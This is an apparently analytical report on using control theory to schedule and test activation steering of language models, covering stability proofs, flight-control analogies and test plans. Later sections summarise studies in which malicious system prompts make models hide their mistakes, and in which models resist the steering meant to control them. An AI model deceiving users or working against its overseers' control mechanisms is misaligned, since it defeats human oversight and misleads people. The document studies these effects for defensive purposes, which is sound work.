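Shamma and Athans devised the earlier example of a loop that is stable at every constant θ between −1 and 1 but unstable when θ = cos 2t. The plant is

ÿ + 0.2ẏ + (1 + 0.5θ) y = u,

where y is the output and u the control input. It behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness depends on θ. At any constant θ, oscillations of the uncontrolled plant shrink by about 10% per unit of time.

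Bernhardsson and Åström point out that the combined response of the plant and its controller does not depend on θ. Since the plant's own response depends on θ, the controller must be cancelling the resonance. It blocks signals at the resonant frequency, so the feedback adds no damping there and the loop relies on the little damping the plant already has.

That damping is enough at constant θ, but when the stiffness varies at twice the natural frequency, it adds energy to the oscillation at a rate of about 0.5/4 = 0.125, while damping removes energy at a rate of 0.1. The uncontrolled plant's oscillation therefore grows by about 2.5% per unit of time, or 17% per cycle.

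A controller that added damping, such as u = −0.2ẏ, would avoid this because it doubles the damping rate to 0.2, which exceeds 0.125. The plant's response would then differ from one constant θ to another, so this controller would look less consistent in frozen tests than the one that fails. Likewise, a steering law that scores equally well in every context may still fail when the context changes.

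### Guarantees for slow changes

The classical theorem concerns a system ẋ = A(θ(t)) x, where x is the vector of deviations. Suppose deviations die away at every constant θ, at no less than some common rate. Then there is a number ε > 0 such that the system is also stable for varying θ, provided that

‖dA/dt‖ ≤ ε at all times.

One proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that must always decrease. For each θ, the engineer finds a matrix P(θ) such that V = xᵀP(θ)x falls at the rate |x|² while θ is constant. When θ varies, P varies too, which adds xᵀ(dP/dt)x to the rate of change of V. If ‖dP/dt‖ stays below 1, V still falls because the added term is smaller than |x|².

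For the uncontrolled plant in the example, this calculation guarantees stability if θ changes by less than about 0.19 per unit of time. That covers θ = cos ωt for ω up to 0.19. The plant is actually stable for every ω up to roughly 1.8, so this limit is about ten times stricter than necessary for variations of this form. A better choice of P might narrow the gap.

Leith and Leithead explain that such conservatism is typical, since the theorems give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. The permitted rate of change also trades off against robustness, because the varying system keeps the full safety margins of the frozen designs only as that rate approaches zero.

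For a nonlinear plant, the classical results also require the system to start near an equilibrium and stay near one. This requirement is harder to meet when the controller is scheduled on one of the plant's own outputs. Leith and Leithead found that Shamma and Athans's conditions for this case generally confine the output to a small region, but a schedule has to cover a wide range.

Engineers often cite these theorems to justify a design, but according to Leith and Leithead they rarely work out how slow the variation has to be for their own application. The conditions involve quantities that are hard to evaluate. Anyone who justifies a steering schedule by saying that the context changes slowly also has to work out how slow the change must be, and knows less about the language model than a control engineer knows about the plant.

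### Guarantees for fast changes

A single Lyapunov function that works for every θ removes the limit on speed. The engineer looks for one constant matrix P for which V = xᵀPx decreases at every θ in the range:

A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ) < 0,

where "< 0" means that the left side is negative definite. Since V decreases whatever θ is at that moment, it doesn't matter how quickly θ moves. The entries of P appear linearly in this condition, which makes it a linear matrix inequality, and standard software can solve such problems. If A is a linear function of θ, checking the two ends of the range is enough.

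No such P exists for the example plant over the whole range from −1 to 1, because θ = cos 2t makes it unstable. The small-gain theorem shows how far the range has to shrink. It treats the varying part as a separate block in a feedback loop,

ÿ + 0.2ẏ + y = −0.5θy,

and guarantees stability if a signal gets weaker on every trip around the loop. The left side amplifies a signal by at most a factor of 5.03, at resonance, and the right side by at most 0.5|θ|. The product is below 1 if |θ| stays below about 0.4.

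The designer can therefore guarantee stability over the full range of θ at rates up to 0.19, or at any rate if |θ| stays below 0.4. A Lyapunov function that depends on θ, combined with a stated rate limit, can cover cases in between.

Bernhardsson and Åström describe a 1995 result by Apkarian and Gahinet that applies the small-gain idea to controller design. The plant and the controller both depend on θ in a specified way, and solving a linear matrix inequality gives a controller that is stable for every variation of θ within a limit. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary.

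All these methods need A(θ) and a limit on θ, and nobody has either for the token loop of a real language model.

### PID Steering's guarantee for the average error

The stability analysis by Nguyen and colleagues concerns the average error ē(k) at layer k, which is the mean activation of the wanted examples minus that of the steered ones. They derive

ē(k+1) = Ā(k) [ē(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where Ā(k) is the layer's average Jacobian and u(k) is the edit. The disturbance w(k) contains the differences between examples that averaging ignores, as well as the error from linearising the layers.

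With proportional control, u = K_p ē. Let M be an upper limit on how much any layer's average Jacobian can lengthen a vector, and let q = M|1 − K_p|. If q is below 1, then

|ē(k)| ≤ qᵏ |ē(0)| + w_max / (1 − q),

where w_max is the size of the largest disturbance. This property is called input-to-state stability, because the initial error fades and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. For M = 1.5 and K_p = 0.8, q is 0.3, so the remaining error is at most 1.4 times w_max. If M were 10, K_p would have to be between 0.9 and 1.1.

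The bound holds even when layers differ abruptly from one to the next, because every layer shrinks the length of the error vector, which therefore works as a common Lyapunov function. Nguyen's group also proves that a constant disturbance leaves a lasting error under proportional control.

Their proof for the integral term contains a sign error. It claims stability whenever q + Mh < 1, where h is the integral gain, and relies on the eigenvalues of the matrix

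[[q, Mh], [1, 1]].

The last term of this matrix's characteristic polynomial should be q − Mh, but the proof has q + Mh. With the correct sign, one eigenvalue is always above 1 when Mh is positive, so the argument fails. The claim itself is also false in general. If each layer multiplies the error by −0.5, with K_p = 0 and h = 0.1, then q + Mh is 0.55, but the error eventually grows by about 3% per layer.

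The condition does work for a single number that every layer multiplies by the same positive factor. That case is closer to what Nguyen and colleagues report, which is that the errors at different layers point in broadly similar directions without steering. Their theorem for full PID control assumes the same condition, so it has the same gap. The bound for proportional control is unaffected.

Their theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot has a different problem. The proof compares the controllers with and without this term one step before the peak, and assumes that both reached that point with the same error and the same accumulated sum. But the derivative term changes the error and the sum in earlier steps, which is how it could increase the overshoot in the earlier one-number example.

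Even the valid bound covers only the average error, not the differences between texts. If each layer amplifies those differences by 10%, they are about 17 times as large after 30 layers, regardless of the gains.

### A-LQR's bound on tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound for an individual text within one forward pass. Let δz(k) be the activation's deviation from the reference path at layer k. Under the controller u = −K(k) δz(k), it follows

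δz(k+1) = [A(k) − K(k)] δz(k) + r(k) + ε(k),

up to the sign of ε. The remainder r is the error from treating the layer as linear. The term ε arises because the reference path is an average of many activations, and no single text has to follow it exactly. The theorem assumes that the layers are smooth and that

|r(k)| ≤ ½ L(k) |δz(k)|²

near the reference path, where L(k) measures how curved the layer's response is. Adding up what each layer contributes, and how later layers shrink or amplify it, gives a bound on the deviation at every layer.

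Because the remainder grows with the square of the deviation, the bound is useful only near the path. Suppose δz is a single number, A − K is 0.5, L is 0.1 and ε is zero. A deviation of 5 is then at most 3.75 after the next layer. For a deviation of 12, the bound is 13.2, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the deviation shrinks.

The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, whereas A-LQR measures only the reading along the steering vector v. The matrix for A-LQR's steering law should therefore be A − Kvvᵀ instead of A − K. A-LQR does not correct a deviation at right angles to v, although later layers may turn it into an error along v. The accompanying bound on the reading also assumes that the reference path is already at the setpoint, and whether it is depends on the choice of λ.

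To test the theorem, Skifstad's group tracked reference paths on Gemma-2-2B and compared the errors with the bound. The bound held at every layer in ten runs. However, they estimated L as the largest value in a sample of similar runs, so an unusual prompt could have a larger L and an error above the bound. They note that other methods can give an estimate that exceeds the true L with a known probability.

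The bound applies to each token separately. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the randomness of sampling as a disturbance, but their theorem does not cover how errors build up from token to token.

### CLABS, a gate with feedback between tokens

CLABS, the method of Eshraghi and colleagues, closes the token loop. Its gate uses the current error e, in standard deviations, and a running average of recent errors,

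ē(t) = (1 − β) ē(t−1) + β e(t),

to set the probability of steering,

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, limited to between 0 and 1.

Eshraghi and colleagues build the steering vector from a sparse autoencoder. They take the ten features that are most active in examples of the behaviour compared with neutral text, and add up their directions. The software reads and edits activations only at the sixteenth layer. After an edit, it restores the activation's original length and keeps the reading between 0 and 40.

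In the main experiments, κ₁ was 1.0, κ₂ and β were both 0.2, and the setpoint was 0.75. The running average therefore covers roughly the last five tokens. With steering on, the researchers adjusted p₀ until the gate steered the intended share of tokens in 100 calibration examples. They did the same for the other gates and evaluated all of them on 300 new prompts with three random seeds.

The experiments covered reducing toxicity and inducing fear or sadness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. CFP, a simple threshold rule, steers the tokens with the lowest readings. Apart from CLABS, the other gates chose tokens at random, by the model's uncertainty, or by how well the autoencoder could reconstruct the activation. When the gates could steer only a small share of tokens, CLABS and CFP changed behaviour two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty gates. Steering about half the tokens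 with CLABS produced 89–92% of the emotional change from steering all of them.

The researchers also checked whether steering against toxicity made Gemma less helpful on 200 ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answer more often.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
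|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | – | – | 23.0 |
| Every token | 100% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random | 50% | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| CFP | 50% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS | 50% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Choosing the tokens carefully clearly helped, but CLABS and CFP were almost equal. Steering towards fear was harder to combine with helpfulness. With half the tokens steered, CLABS's win rates fell to 44.6% and 46.2%.

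Another experiment removed parts of the controller while keeping the share of steered tokens at 50%. The table gives the reduction in Gemma's toxicity score and the perplexity of its text, which was 8.4 without steering.

| Signal that sets the probability | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant probability) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
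| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the current error. Adding the running average increased the reduction by 0.03, but each figure had a standard deviation of 0.02 over three seeds, so the running average plausibly helps a little.

### The stability region for CLABS

The stability analysis assumes that the reading s responds to steering as

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m(t) + noise,

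where m is 1 if the gate steers the token and 0 otherwise. The persistence φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next token. The steering gain g is how much steering one token raises the next reading, and s₀ is the level to which the reading settles without steering.

As long as p stays strictly between 0 and 1, the following matrix turns the pair (e, ē) at one token into the pair at the next, apart from a constant and noise:

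A = [[a, −gκ₂], [βa, 1 − β − βgκ₂]], with a = φ − gκ₁.

The loop is stable on average if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this holds when

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ₂ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β.

The condition on *a* keeps the response to the current error from reversing that error. The limit on κ₂ is looser when β is small, because a long average changes slowly.

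The average error then settles at

N / (1 − φ + g(κ₁ + κ₂)), where N = (1 − φ)(s* − s₀) − g p₀

and s* is the setpoint. A higher κ₂ makes this error smaller but can't remove it, because the running average, unlike an ordinary integral term, gradually forgets old errors.

Eshraghi and colleagues state that this is a certificate for the linear approximation, not a worst-case guarantee for real text generation. Their settings make the condition on p hard to meet. With κ₁ = 1, an extra error of one standard deviation moves p by 1, from never steering to always steering. If the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is strictly between its limits for at most about 38% of tokens.

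The assumption that g is constant is also doubtful. CLABS reads and edits the same layer, so an edit can affect the next reading only by changing which token the model samples. Most edits may therefore have no effect on the next reading, while the few that change the token may have a large effect.

Eshraghi's group swept both gains and measured toxicity, perplexity and diversity, but the appendix gives no estimates of φ or g, so it is unclear which settings met the stability condition. With κ₁ = 1, the condition requires g to be no larger than φ. A designer could estimate φ and g by steering tokens at random and fitting the next reading to the current one and to whether the gate steered.

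### When the steering gain changes with context

Suppose φ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and both controller gains are 0.4. In a context where g = 0.5, the matrix is

[[0.6, −0.2], [0.3, 0.4]],

with a spectral radius of about 0.55, so errors fade quickly. In a context where g = 5, it is

[[−1.2, −2], [−0.6, −0.5]],

with a spectral radius of 2.0. If e and ē both start at 1, e becomes −3.2, 6.0 and −12.2 over the next three tokens. In practice, the limits on p would stop this growth, and the gate would swing between steering nearly every token and steering almost none.

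The simplest form of gain scheduling sets both gains to 0.2/g, which restores the first matrix exactly in either context. However, the theorem assumes that φ, g and s₀ are constant, so it proves stability within each context but not during transitions between them.

Even with the matrix restored, the contexts differ in noise and settled error. Each random decision whether to steer adds noise with a standard deviation of up to g/2, which is 0.25 in one context and 2.5 in the other. The settled error differs because N contains g p₀. If g is proportional to steering strength, the designer can avoid both differences by scheduling the strength so that g is 0.5 in every context.

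A common Lyapunov function can cover the passage itself in this simple model. Imagine two runs through the same sequence of contexts that start with different errors, and let e and ē now be the differences between the runs. Write x for g times the controller gain. Leaving out the noise, the differences follow

e(t+1) = (0.8 − x) e(t) − x ē(t)

ē(t+1) = 0.5(0.8 − x) e(t) + 0.5(1 − x) ē(t).

If x is between 0 and 0.8, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.8 in the equation for e and 0.9 − x in the equation for ē. The larger of |e| and |ē| therefore shrinks by at least 10% at every token, even if x changes from token to token. The argument also covers tokens where p reaches a limit, because a gate at its limit responds less to errors, which has the same effect as a smaller x.

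A correct schedule gives x = 0.2, so the loop tolerates an estimate of g up to four times too low. A sudden rise in g from 0.5 to 5 is outside this range, and x is 2 until the scheduling signal catches up.

Fixed gains of 0.16 would keep x at or below 0.8 in both contexts, so this loop doesn't need a schedule to be stable. For the same N, though, the settled error in the context with g = 0.5 is 1.7 times as large as with gains of 0.4. The calculation assumes that φ stays at 0.8 and that the contexts do not depend on the steering. If the schedule used an internal signal, the two runs could have different gains, and the argument would fail.

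No one seems to have published a proof of stability for a steering law whose gains vary with context. In CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, the steering strength varies with the activation h, but the feedback gains at each layer are fixed. The strength is a linear function, w · h + b, and its slope w is the same for every text. A-LQR also has fixed gains at each layer and a varying output.

A bound like A-LQR's could therefore apply to CLAS, with A(I + swᵀ) as the matrix for each layer, where s is the steering direction. The edit multiplies a deviation in the measured signal by 1 + w · s, so it shrinks the deviation only if w · s is between −2 and 0. Hsu and colleagues fitted w to example answers, so a designer would have to check w · s after training.

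### A stable reading and safe behaviour

All three theorems for steering are about activations, not what the text says. A model that repeats the same phrase forever may have an almost constant reading, so its token loop would look stable. The reading can also track the wrong thing if the steering vector mostly reflects the topic of its training examples.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) tries to guarantee something closer to safety. It trains classifiers on a model's activations for queries and responses labelled safe or unsafe, and uses their boundaries as constraints on generation. The method relies on control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system within a permitted region. If b(h) is positive on the safe side of the boundary, a typical condition for a system that moves in steps is

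b(h_next) ≥ (1 − r) b(h), with r between 0 and 1.

With r = 0.2, for example, b may fall by at most 20% per step. It can approach zero but never become negative, so a system that starts inside the region stays there.

Such a guarantee depends on how accurately the classifier's boundary separates safe replies from unsafe ones. If the classifier misses 5% of unsafe replies, even a barrier that works perfectly will let those replies through. Steering may also increase that share, because moving an activation just across the boundary makes the classifier label the reply safe whether or not the text becomes safe. A designer has to measure the error rate on labelled replies generated under steering, because the rate on ordinary replies may not apply to them.

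## Testing the schedule and planning for its failure

No existing proof covers a steering schedule on a real language model, so the case for deploying such a schedule has to rest mainly on tests. Aircraft engineers also rely on tests, even though they have much better models of the systems they control.

### How engineers check a scheduled flight controller

*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes the process that manufacturers call clearance. Engineers check the controller at every point of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles of attack at which the aircraft may fly. At each point they look for the worst combination of uncertain quantities, such as mass and centre of gravity. To pass, the controller must keep a margin from instability. Engineers must also show that it tolerates errors in the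 air data used to set its gains, and they check the backup control laws used after a sensor fails.

The usual method of testing a grid of conditions can miss failures. In *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, Lowenberg and Jones examined a controller for the Harrier jump jet at seven speeds, from hover to 200 knots. The grid method found no violations at any of them. Lowenberg and Jones then followed the stability margin continuously as they varied the angle of attack and then each uncertain quantity in turn, and found violations at three of the speeds.

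The grid method applied all the aerodynamic uncertainties at once, although applying only some of them usually gave a worse result. It also tested only the extreme values of each quantity, but at 200 knots the worst centre-of-gravity position was about 70% of the way to its limit. Lowenberg and Jones warn that both methods can miss abrupt changes of mode, so engineers need to know in advance where these occur.

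A search of this kind can prove that a controller is unsafe, but finding no violation doesn't prove that it is safe. The same limit applies to tests of a steered language model, which are all searches. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European project on flight control clearance, contrasts such searches with methods that can prove a whole region safe but sometimes fail to clear a region that is safe.

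Grid checks hold the flight condition constant, so engineers also simulate manoeuvres. In one test described by Selier and colleagues, the pilot pulls the nose up sharply, and engineers check whether the angle of attack exceeds 29 degrees or the load exceeds 7 g. Finally, engineers must assess the complete aircraft over its full operating envelope, according to Smith in *Ground and Flight Testing of Digital Flight Control Systems*.

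### The X-31 accident

An X-31 experimental jet crashed on 19 January 1995 because of a wrong scheduling signal. Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012), in *Breaking the mishap chain*, explain that the jet's control gains depended on speed, altitude and angle of attack. Ice in the airspeed probe made the reading fall well below the true speed, so the controller used gains that were far too high and the aircraft became unstable. The pilot ejected and suffered serious back injuries.

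In the elevator example at the start, a controller that read half the true speed would use four times the right gain, enough to make the loop unstable.

The X-31 had two air data computers, and its control system could detect a fault only if their outputs differed. But both took their readings from the same probe, so they gave the same wrong speed. The aircraft also had a backup mode with fixed gains that was stable over a wide range of conditions without air data. The pilot could have selected it by pressing one button, but nobody told him in time that the probe had no heating.

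Simulations before the first flight had shown that false pressure readings could cause the loss of the aircraft. Engineers judged such a failure implausible and did not file a problem report. Later safety reviews assumed that the control system would detect bad air data and alert the pilot.

### A test plan for steering

Each of these checks has a counterpart for steering. The examples use the invented model B, which needs a strength of 2.0 for medical questions and 3.75 for role-play.

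| Flight test | Steering test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points of the flight envelope | New prompts from each context | Medical questions at 2.0 |
| Conditions between grid points | Mixtures of contexts | A fictional doctor gives real dosage advice |
| Manoeuvres | Changes of context within a conversation | Ten turns of role-play, then a medical question |
| Sensor errors | Wrong gate readings | A medical question at 3.75 |

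In the first test, the designer should check the margin around each chosen strength as well as the strength itself. Running each context at 0.7 and 1.5 times its normal strength shows how much error the schedule tolerates. Medical questions would pass at both 1.4 and 3.0, although 3.0 is the top of their acceptable range.

Tests should mix contexts in different proportions, because a blend can fail when one context makes up nearly all of the text. They should also switch contexts in both directions and at different points in the conversation, since a switch after twenty turns leaves far more steered text in the cache than a switch after one.

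To test the effect of wrong readings, the designer can force the gate to report another context, stay stuck at its last value or respond late. The designer can then measure the harm from gate errors separately from their frequency. If the gate misreads 2% of medical questions and the wrong strength ruins 40% of those answers, gate errors ruin about 0.8% of all medical answers. This estimate assumes that misread questions are otherwise ordinary. They may be unusually difficult, so the designer should also collect and test questions that the gate actually misreads.

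### How many conversations to test

If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A designer who sees no failures in 300 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Twelve contexts have 12 × 11 = 132 transitions to test, counting each direction separately because moving from role-play to medical questions is a different test from moving the other way. Bounding each transition's failure rate at 1% takes 300 conversations per transition, or 132 × 300 = 39,600 in total.

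With 300 conversations per transition, six or seven of the 132 transitions would still pass by luck if each had a true failure rate of 1%. For 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, the designer needs about 784 conversations per transition, or 103,500 in total. Even a good schedule with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 40 times in 39,600 conversations. The plan could therefore allow one failure per transition, which raises the number of conversations for each from 300 to about 470.

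The judge that scores the conversations matters too. If it misses 20% of failures, a 1% bound takes 375 conversations instead of 300.

A designer can reduce the total in several ways:

- **Longer conversations.** A conversation that visits all twelve contexts contains 11 transitions, and twelve well-chosen orders include each of the 132 exactly once. Running each order with 300 different sets of prompts takes only 3,600 conversations. The bounds then apply to long conversations, where the cause of a failure may lie several contexts back.
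- **Looser bounds where failure does little harm.** Suppose only the 22 transitions into and out of medical questions need the 1% bound, and 5% is enough for the other 110. The total is then 22 × 300 + 110 × 60 = 13,200.
- **Grouping contexts that share a steering law.** If the twelve contexts use only three laws, there are six ordered changes of law, which take 1,800 conversations. This assumes that contexts with the same law respond alike, which the designer should check on a sample.

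Drawing 300 conversations at random from all the transitions takes even less work, but it bounds only the average failure rate. A single transition that always fails adds only 0.76 percentage points to that average, and there is a 10% chance that the 300 conversations would not include it.

These bounds also assume that conversations in use resemble the test conversations. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that make the steering fail. A schedule with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests, yet an attacker who tries 3,000 different inputs should expect about three of them to work. The designer therefore also needs tests by people trying to break the system. These tests can find weaknesses, but they can't bound the failure rate under attack.

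### What to measure besides the target behaviour

A steering schedule can produce the intended behaviour and still make the model worse in other ways. The designer should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts for fluency, general ability and refusals of harmless requests. Even when the steering strength is learned, as in CLAS, steering can badly damage performance on unrelated tasks.

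Herbster and colleagues point out that SteeringSafety, a 2025 benchmark with 17 safety datasets, does not measure whether steered text is coherent. Tests on the benchmark showed that steering one behaviour often changes others unintentionally.

Detecting a small loss of ability takes many questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

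The designer should report the failure rate in the worst context as well as the average. If steering fails 0.5% of the time in eleven contexts and 30% of the time in the twelfth, the average is only 3%. The worst of twelve measured rates is partly due to chance, so the designer should measure that context again with new prompts.

Automatic judges need checking against human scores. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tried a judge meant to recognise gradual recovery from steering. The judge gave its highest-rated samples an average score of 8.2, but people who scored the same samples blind gave them an average of 3.3. The researchers did not use that judge for their numerical results.

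### Steering under malicious system prompts

The April 2026 study by Herbster and colleagues is unusual in testing steering on open-ended answers and multi-turn conversations. In the honesty tests, the system prompt (the operator's instruction to the model before a conversation starts) gave the model a role and described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt ended with an instruction either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect questions about it. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest.

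The researchers built the steering vector from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others. For compassion, they used 50 emotionally difficult user prompts to build the vector and 40 to test it. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with coherence in brackets.

| System prompt | Steering law | Tokens steered | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
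| Good | None | – | 93 (95) | 81 (94) |
| Malicious | None | – | 24 (94) | 25 (88) |
| Malicious | Constant addition | Prompt and reply | 75 (89) | 78 (87) |
| Malicious | Conditional setpoint | Prompt and reply | 77 (87) | 75 (91) |
| Malicious | Mirror | Prompt and reply | 62 (89) | 71 (95) |
| Malicious | Constant addition | Reply only | 38 (91) | 62 (93) |
| Malicious | Conditional setpoint | Reply only | 42 (89) | 62 (94) |
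| Malicious | Mirror | Reply only | 42 (91) | 62 (94) |

Steering restored most of the compassion but left a clear gap in honesty. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers and strengths using the same prompts they tested on, so results on new prompts could be somewhat lower.

Honesty recovered much less when the researchers steered only the reply than when they also steered the malicious instructions. This matters for scheduling because a schedule that starts steering in the middle of a conversation similarly leaves the earlier tokens in the cache unsteered. Recomputing the cache with the new law might help, but the researchers did not test this.

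The ability tests revealed harm from a misplaced gate that tests on the honesty scenarios alone would have missed. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering, 78.9% with honesty steering under the mirror law, and 65.8% under the conditional setpoint law. Many tokens in ordinary exam questions had readings below the honesty boundary, so the setpoint law pushed them all the way to its target although they needed no correction. Constant addition, which has no gate, lowered the score by about 13 points.

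The multi-turn tests included 20 scenarios in which a simulated user asked about a different hidden part of a failure in each of five turns. Another 40 conversations, each ten turns long, tested compassion. All three laws restored the target behaviour. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within replies rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine with constant addition, but stayed stable with the mirror law.

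Even if none of the 20 honesty conversations had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 14%. Each conversation also kept the same system prompt and purpose throughout, so the study doesn't test a change of context.

The honesty vector also worked on tasks that the researchers had not used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the setpoint law and 75.5% with the mirror law. In a game where two players secretly work against the rest, steering those two towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the setpoint law and 80% with the mirror law. These results support using one shared honesty vector across contexts, as long as the gate prevents steering on unrelated text.

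### When the model works against the steering

McKenzie and colleagues found that a model sometimes returns to the user's question while steering is still pushing it off topic, which they call endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept. They set the steering strength for each concept so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

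Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". In 3.8% of all answers, the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models did this in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The largest model also differed from the others in training and architecture, so size may not be the cause.

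Restarting doesn't seem to require detecting the steering. When the researchers gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of Llama as the start of its own answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. About 95% of those corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. In another test, the researchers scored the relevance of steered text. It scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after a real self-correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or some process inside the model might oppose the steering.

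To a control engineer, a model that resists steering is a plant with its own feedback loop and a different setpoint. In the simple token loop from the first section, if resistance lowers the share of a displacement that carries over to the next token from 0.9 to 0.5, the same steering strength produces only a fifth of the final displacement. A steering law that adds up errors would then increase the strength. If the model's correction also kept growing, the steering and the correction could both increase indefinitely while the reading hardly changed. The crew and autopilot in the Nagoya accident worked against each other in a similar way.

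The 3.8% figure comes from tests in which the steering conflicted with the user's request and the researchers chose strengths at which recovery was still possible, so it does not estimate how often safety steering would fail. They note that nobody has yet tested resistance to safety-relevant steering, such as steering towards honesty. If resistance to such steering occurred at the same rate, a test of 300 conversations would contain about 11 cases, far too many for a 1% bound.

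A model's resistance to steering may also limit the damage when a gate applies the wrong steering law. But a safety case can't rely on this resistance, because it doesn't depend on whether the steering is helpful or harmful. Designers should score the end of each answer as well as the beginning, count open restarts, and limit how far the steering law can increase the steering strength. They should repeat these tests whenever they change the underlying model.

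### Fallbacks for a context outside the tested range

The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970) covers automatic control systems that an aircraft needs for acceptable handling. It requires a clear warning of any failure that could become unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The pilot must be able to counteract the failure without exceptional skill, by switching the system off or overriding it. The aircraft must remain safely controllable after any single failure.

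A steering system needs the same provisions, starting with a way to detect faults. The software can measure how far the current activations are from those in the tested contexts. It can also compare the gate's output with that of a separate classifier that reads only the user's text. Two probes that read the same activations would be a poor check on each other because they share an input, as the X-31's two computers did.

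The mildest fallback is a conservative default strength. For model B, this could be 2.0, which suits medical questions and coding but is too weak for role-play. Turning steering off can be unsafe because it removes any protection the steering provides. The X-31's backup mode likewise used fixed, nonzero gains.

Limiting the size of the edit protects against errors that the software doesn't detect. In an unknown context, model B's limit could be 3.0, the highest strength that is acceptable in every tested context. Activation capping doesn't provide this protection, because its edit grows as the reading falls.

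Refusing to answer is safer when a bad answer could cause serious harm, but false alarms can lead to many unnecessary refusals. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is outside the tested range, and the detector catches it but also flags 1% of the others. About ten of every eleven refusals would then be false alarms.

Handing conversations over to a person has a similar drawback. A service that flags 1% of its 100,000 daily conversations needs 1,000 reviews a day, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. The model must also do something safe while the user waits, such as explaining the delay without answering the question.

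The designer has to test the fallback like any other steering law, including the switches into and out of it. With twelve contexts, this adds twelve transitions in each direction, which take 7,200 separate conversations to test at the 1% bound.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to replace prompting or fine-tuning with steering. Herbster and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that cast doubt on its effectiveness. In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, simple prompts outperformed steering. In a study of dishonest models by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, steering had only a weak effect on honesty, and fine-tuning worked better. In May 2026, *Steer Like the LLM* reported that steering methods still struggled to outperform prompting. Its steering laws imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, with a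 different strength for each token. The best of them compared well with other steering methods, especially when the text had to stay highly coherent.

Herbster and colleagues argue that better training data and a careful choice of layer explain much of the gap. Their setpoint law reduced dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% for steering in the study by Wang and colleagues. So steering can work much better than earlier results suggested, but this is not a comparison with fine-tuning.

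The main experiment allows a rough comparison with prompting. The good system prompt gave an honesty score of 93 without steering, while steering against the malicious prompt reached at most 77. An operator who controls the system prompt should therefore start with good instructions. Steering is more useful when the instructions may be hostile, because the operator can apply it without relying on them.

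Steering may also help when fine-tuning has damaged a model. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the setpoint law and an honesty vector from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned.

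No developer appears to have published evidence of using activation steering as a safety control in a deployed product. Companies don't have to disclose such use, so some may be using it privately. The extra computation is probably not the main obstacle to deploying simple control laws. On Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues measured 16.3 to 16.5 tokens per second with steering and 16.4 without it, although they tested only one conversation at a time. A company that uses another developer's closed model can't edit the model's activations, so it has to rely on prompts, input and output filters, or whatever fine-tuning the developer offers.
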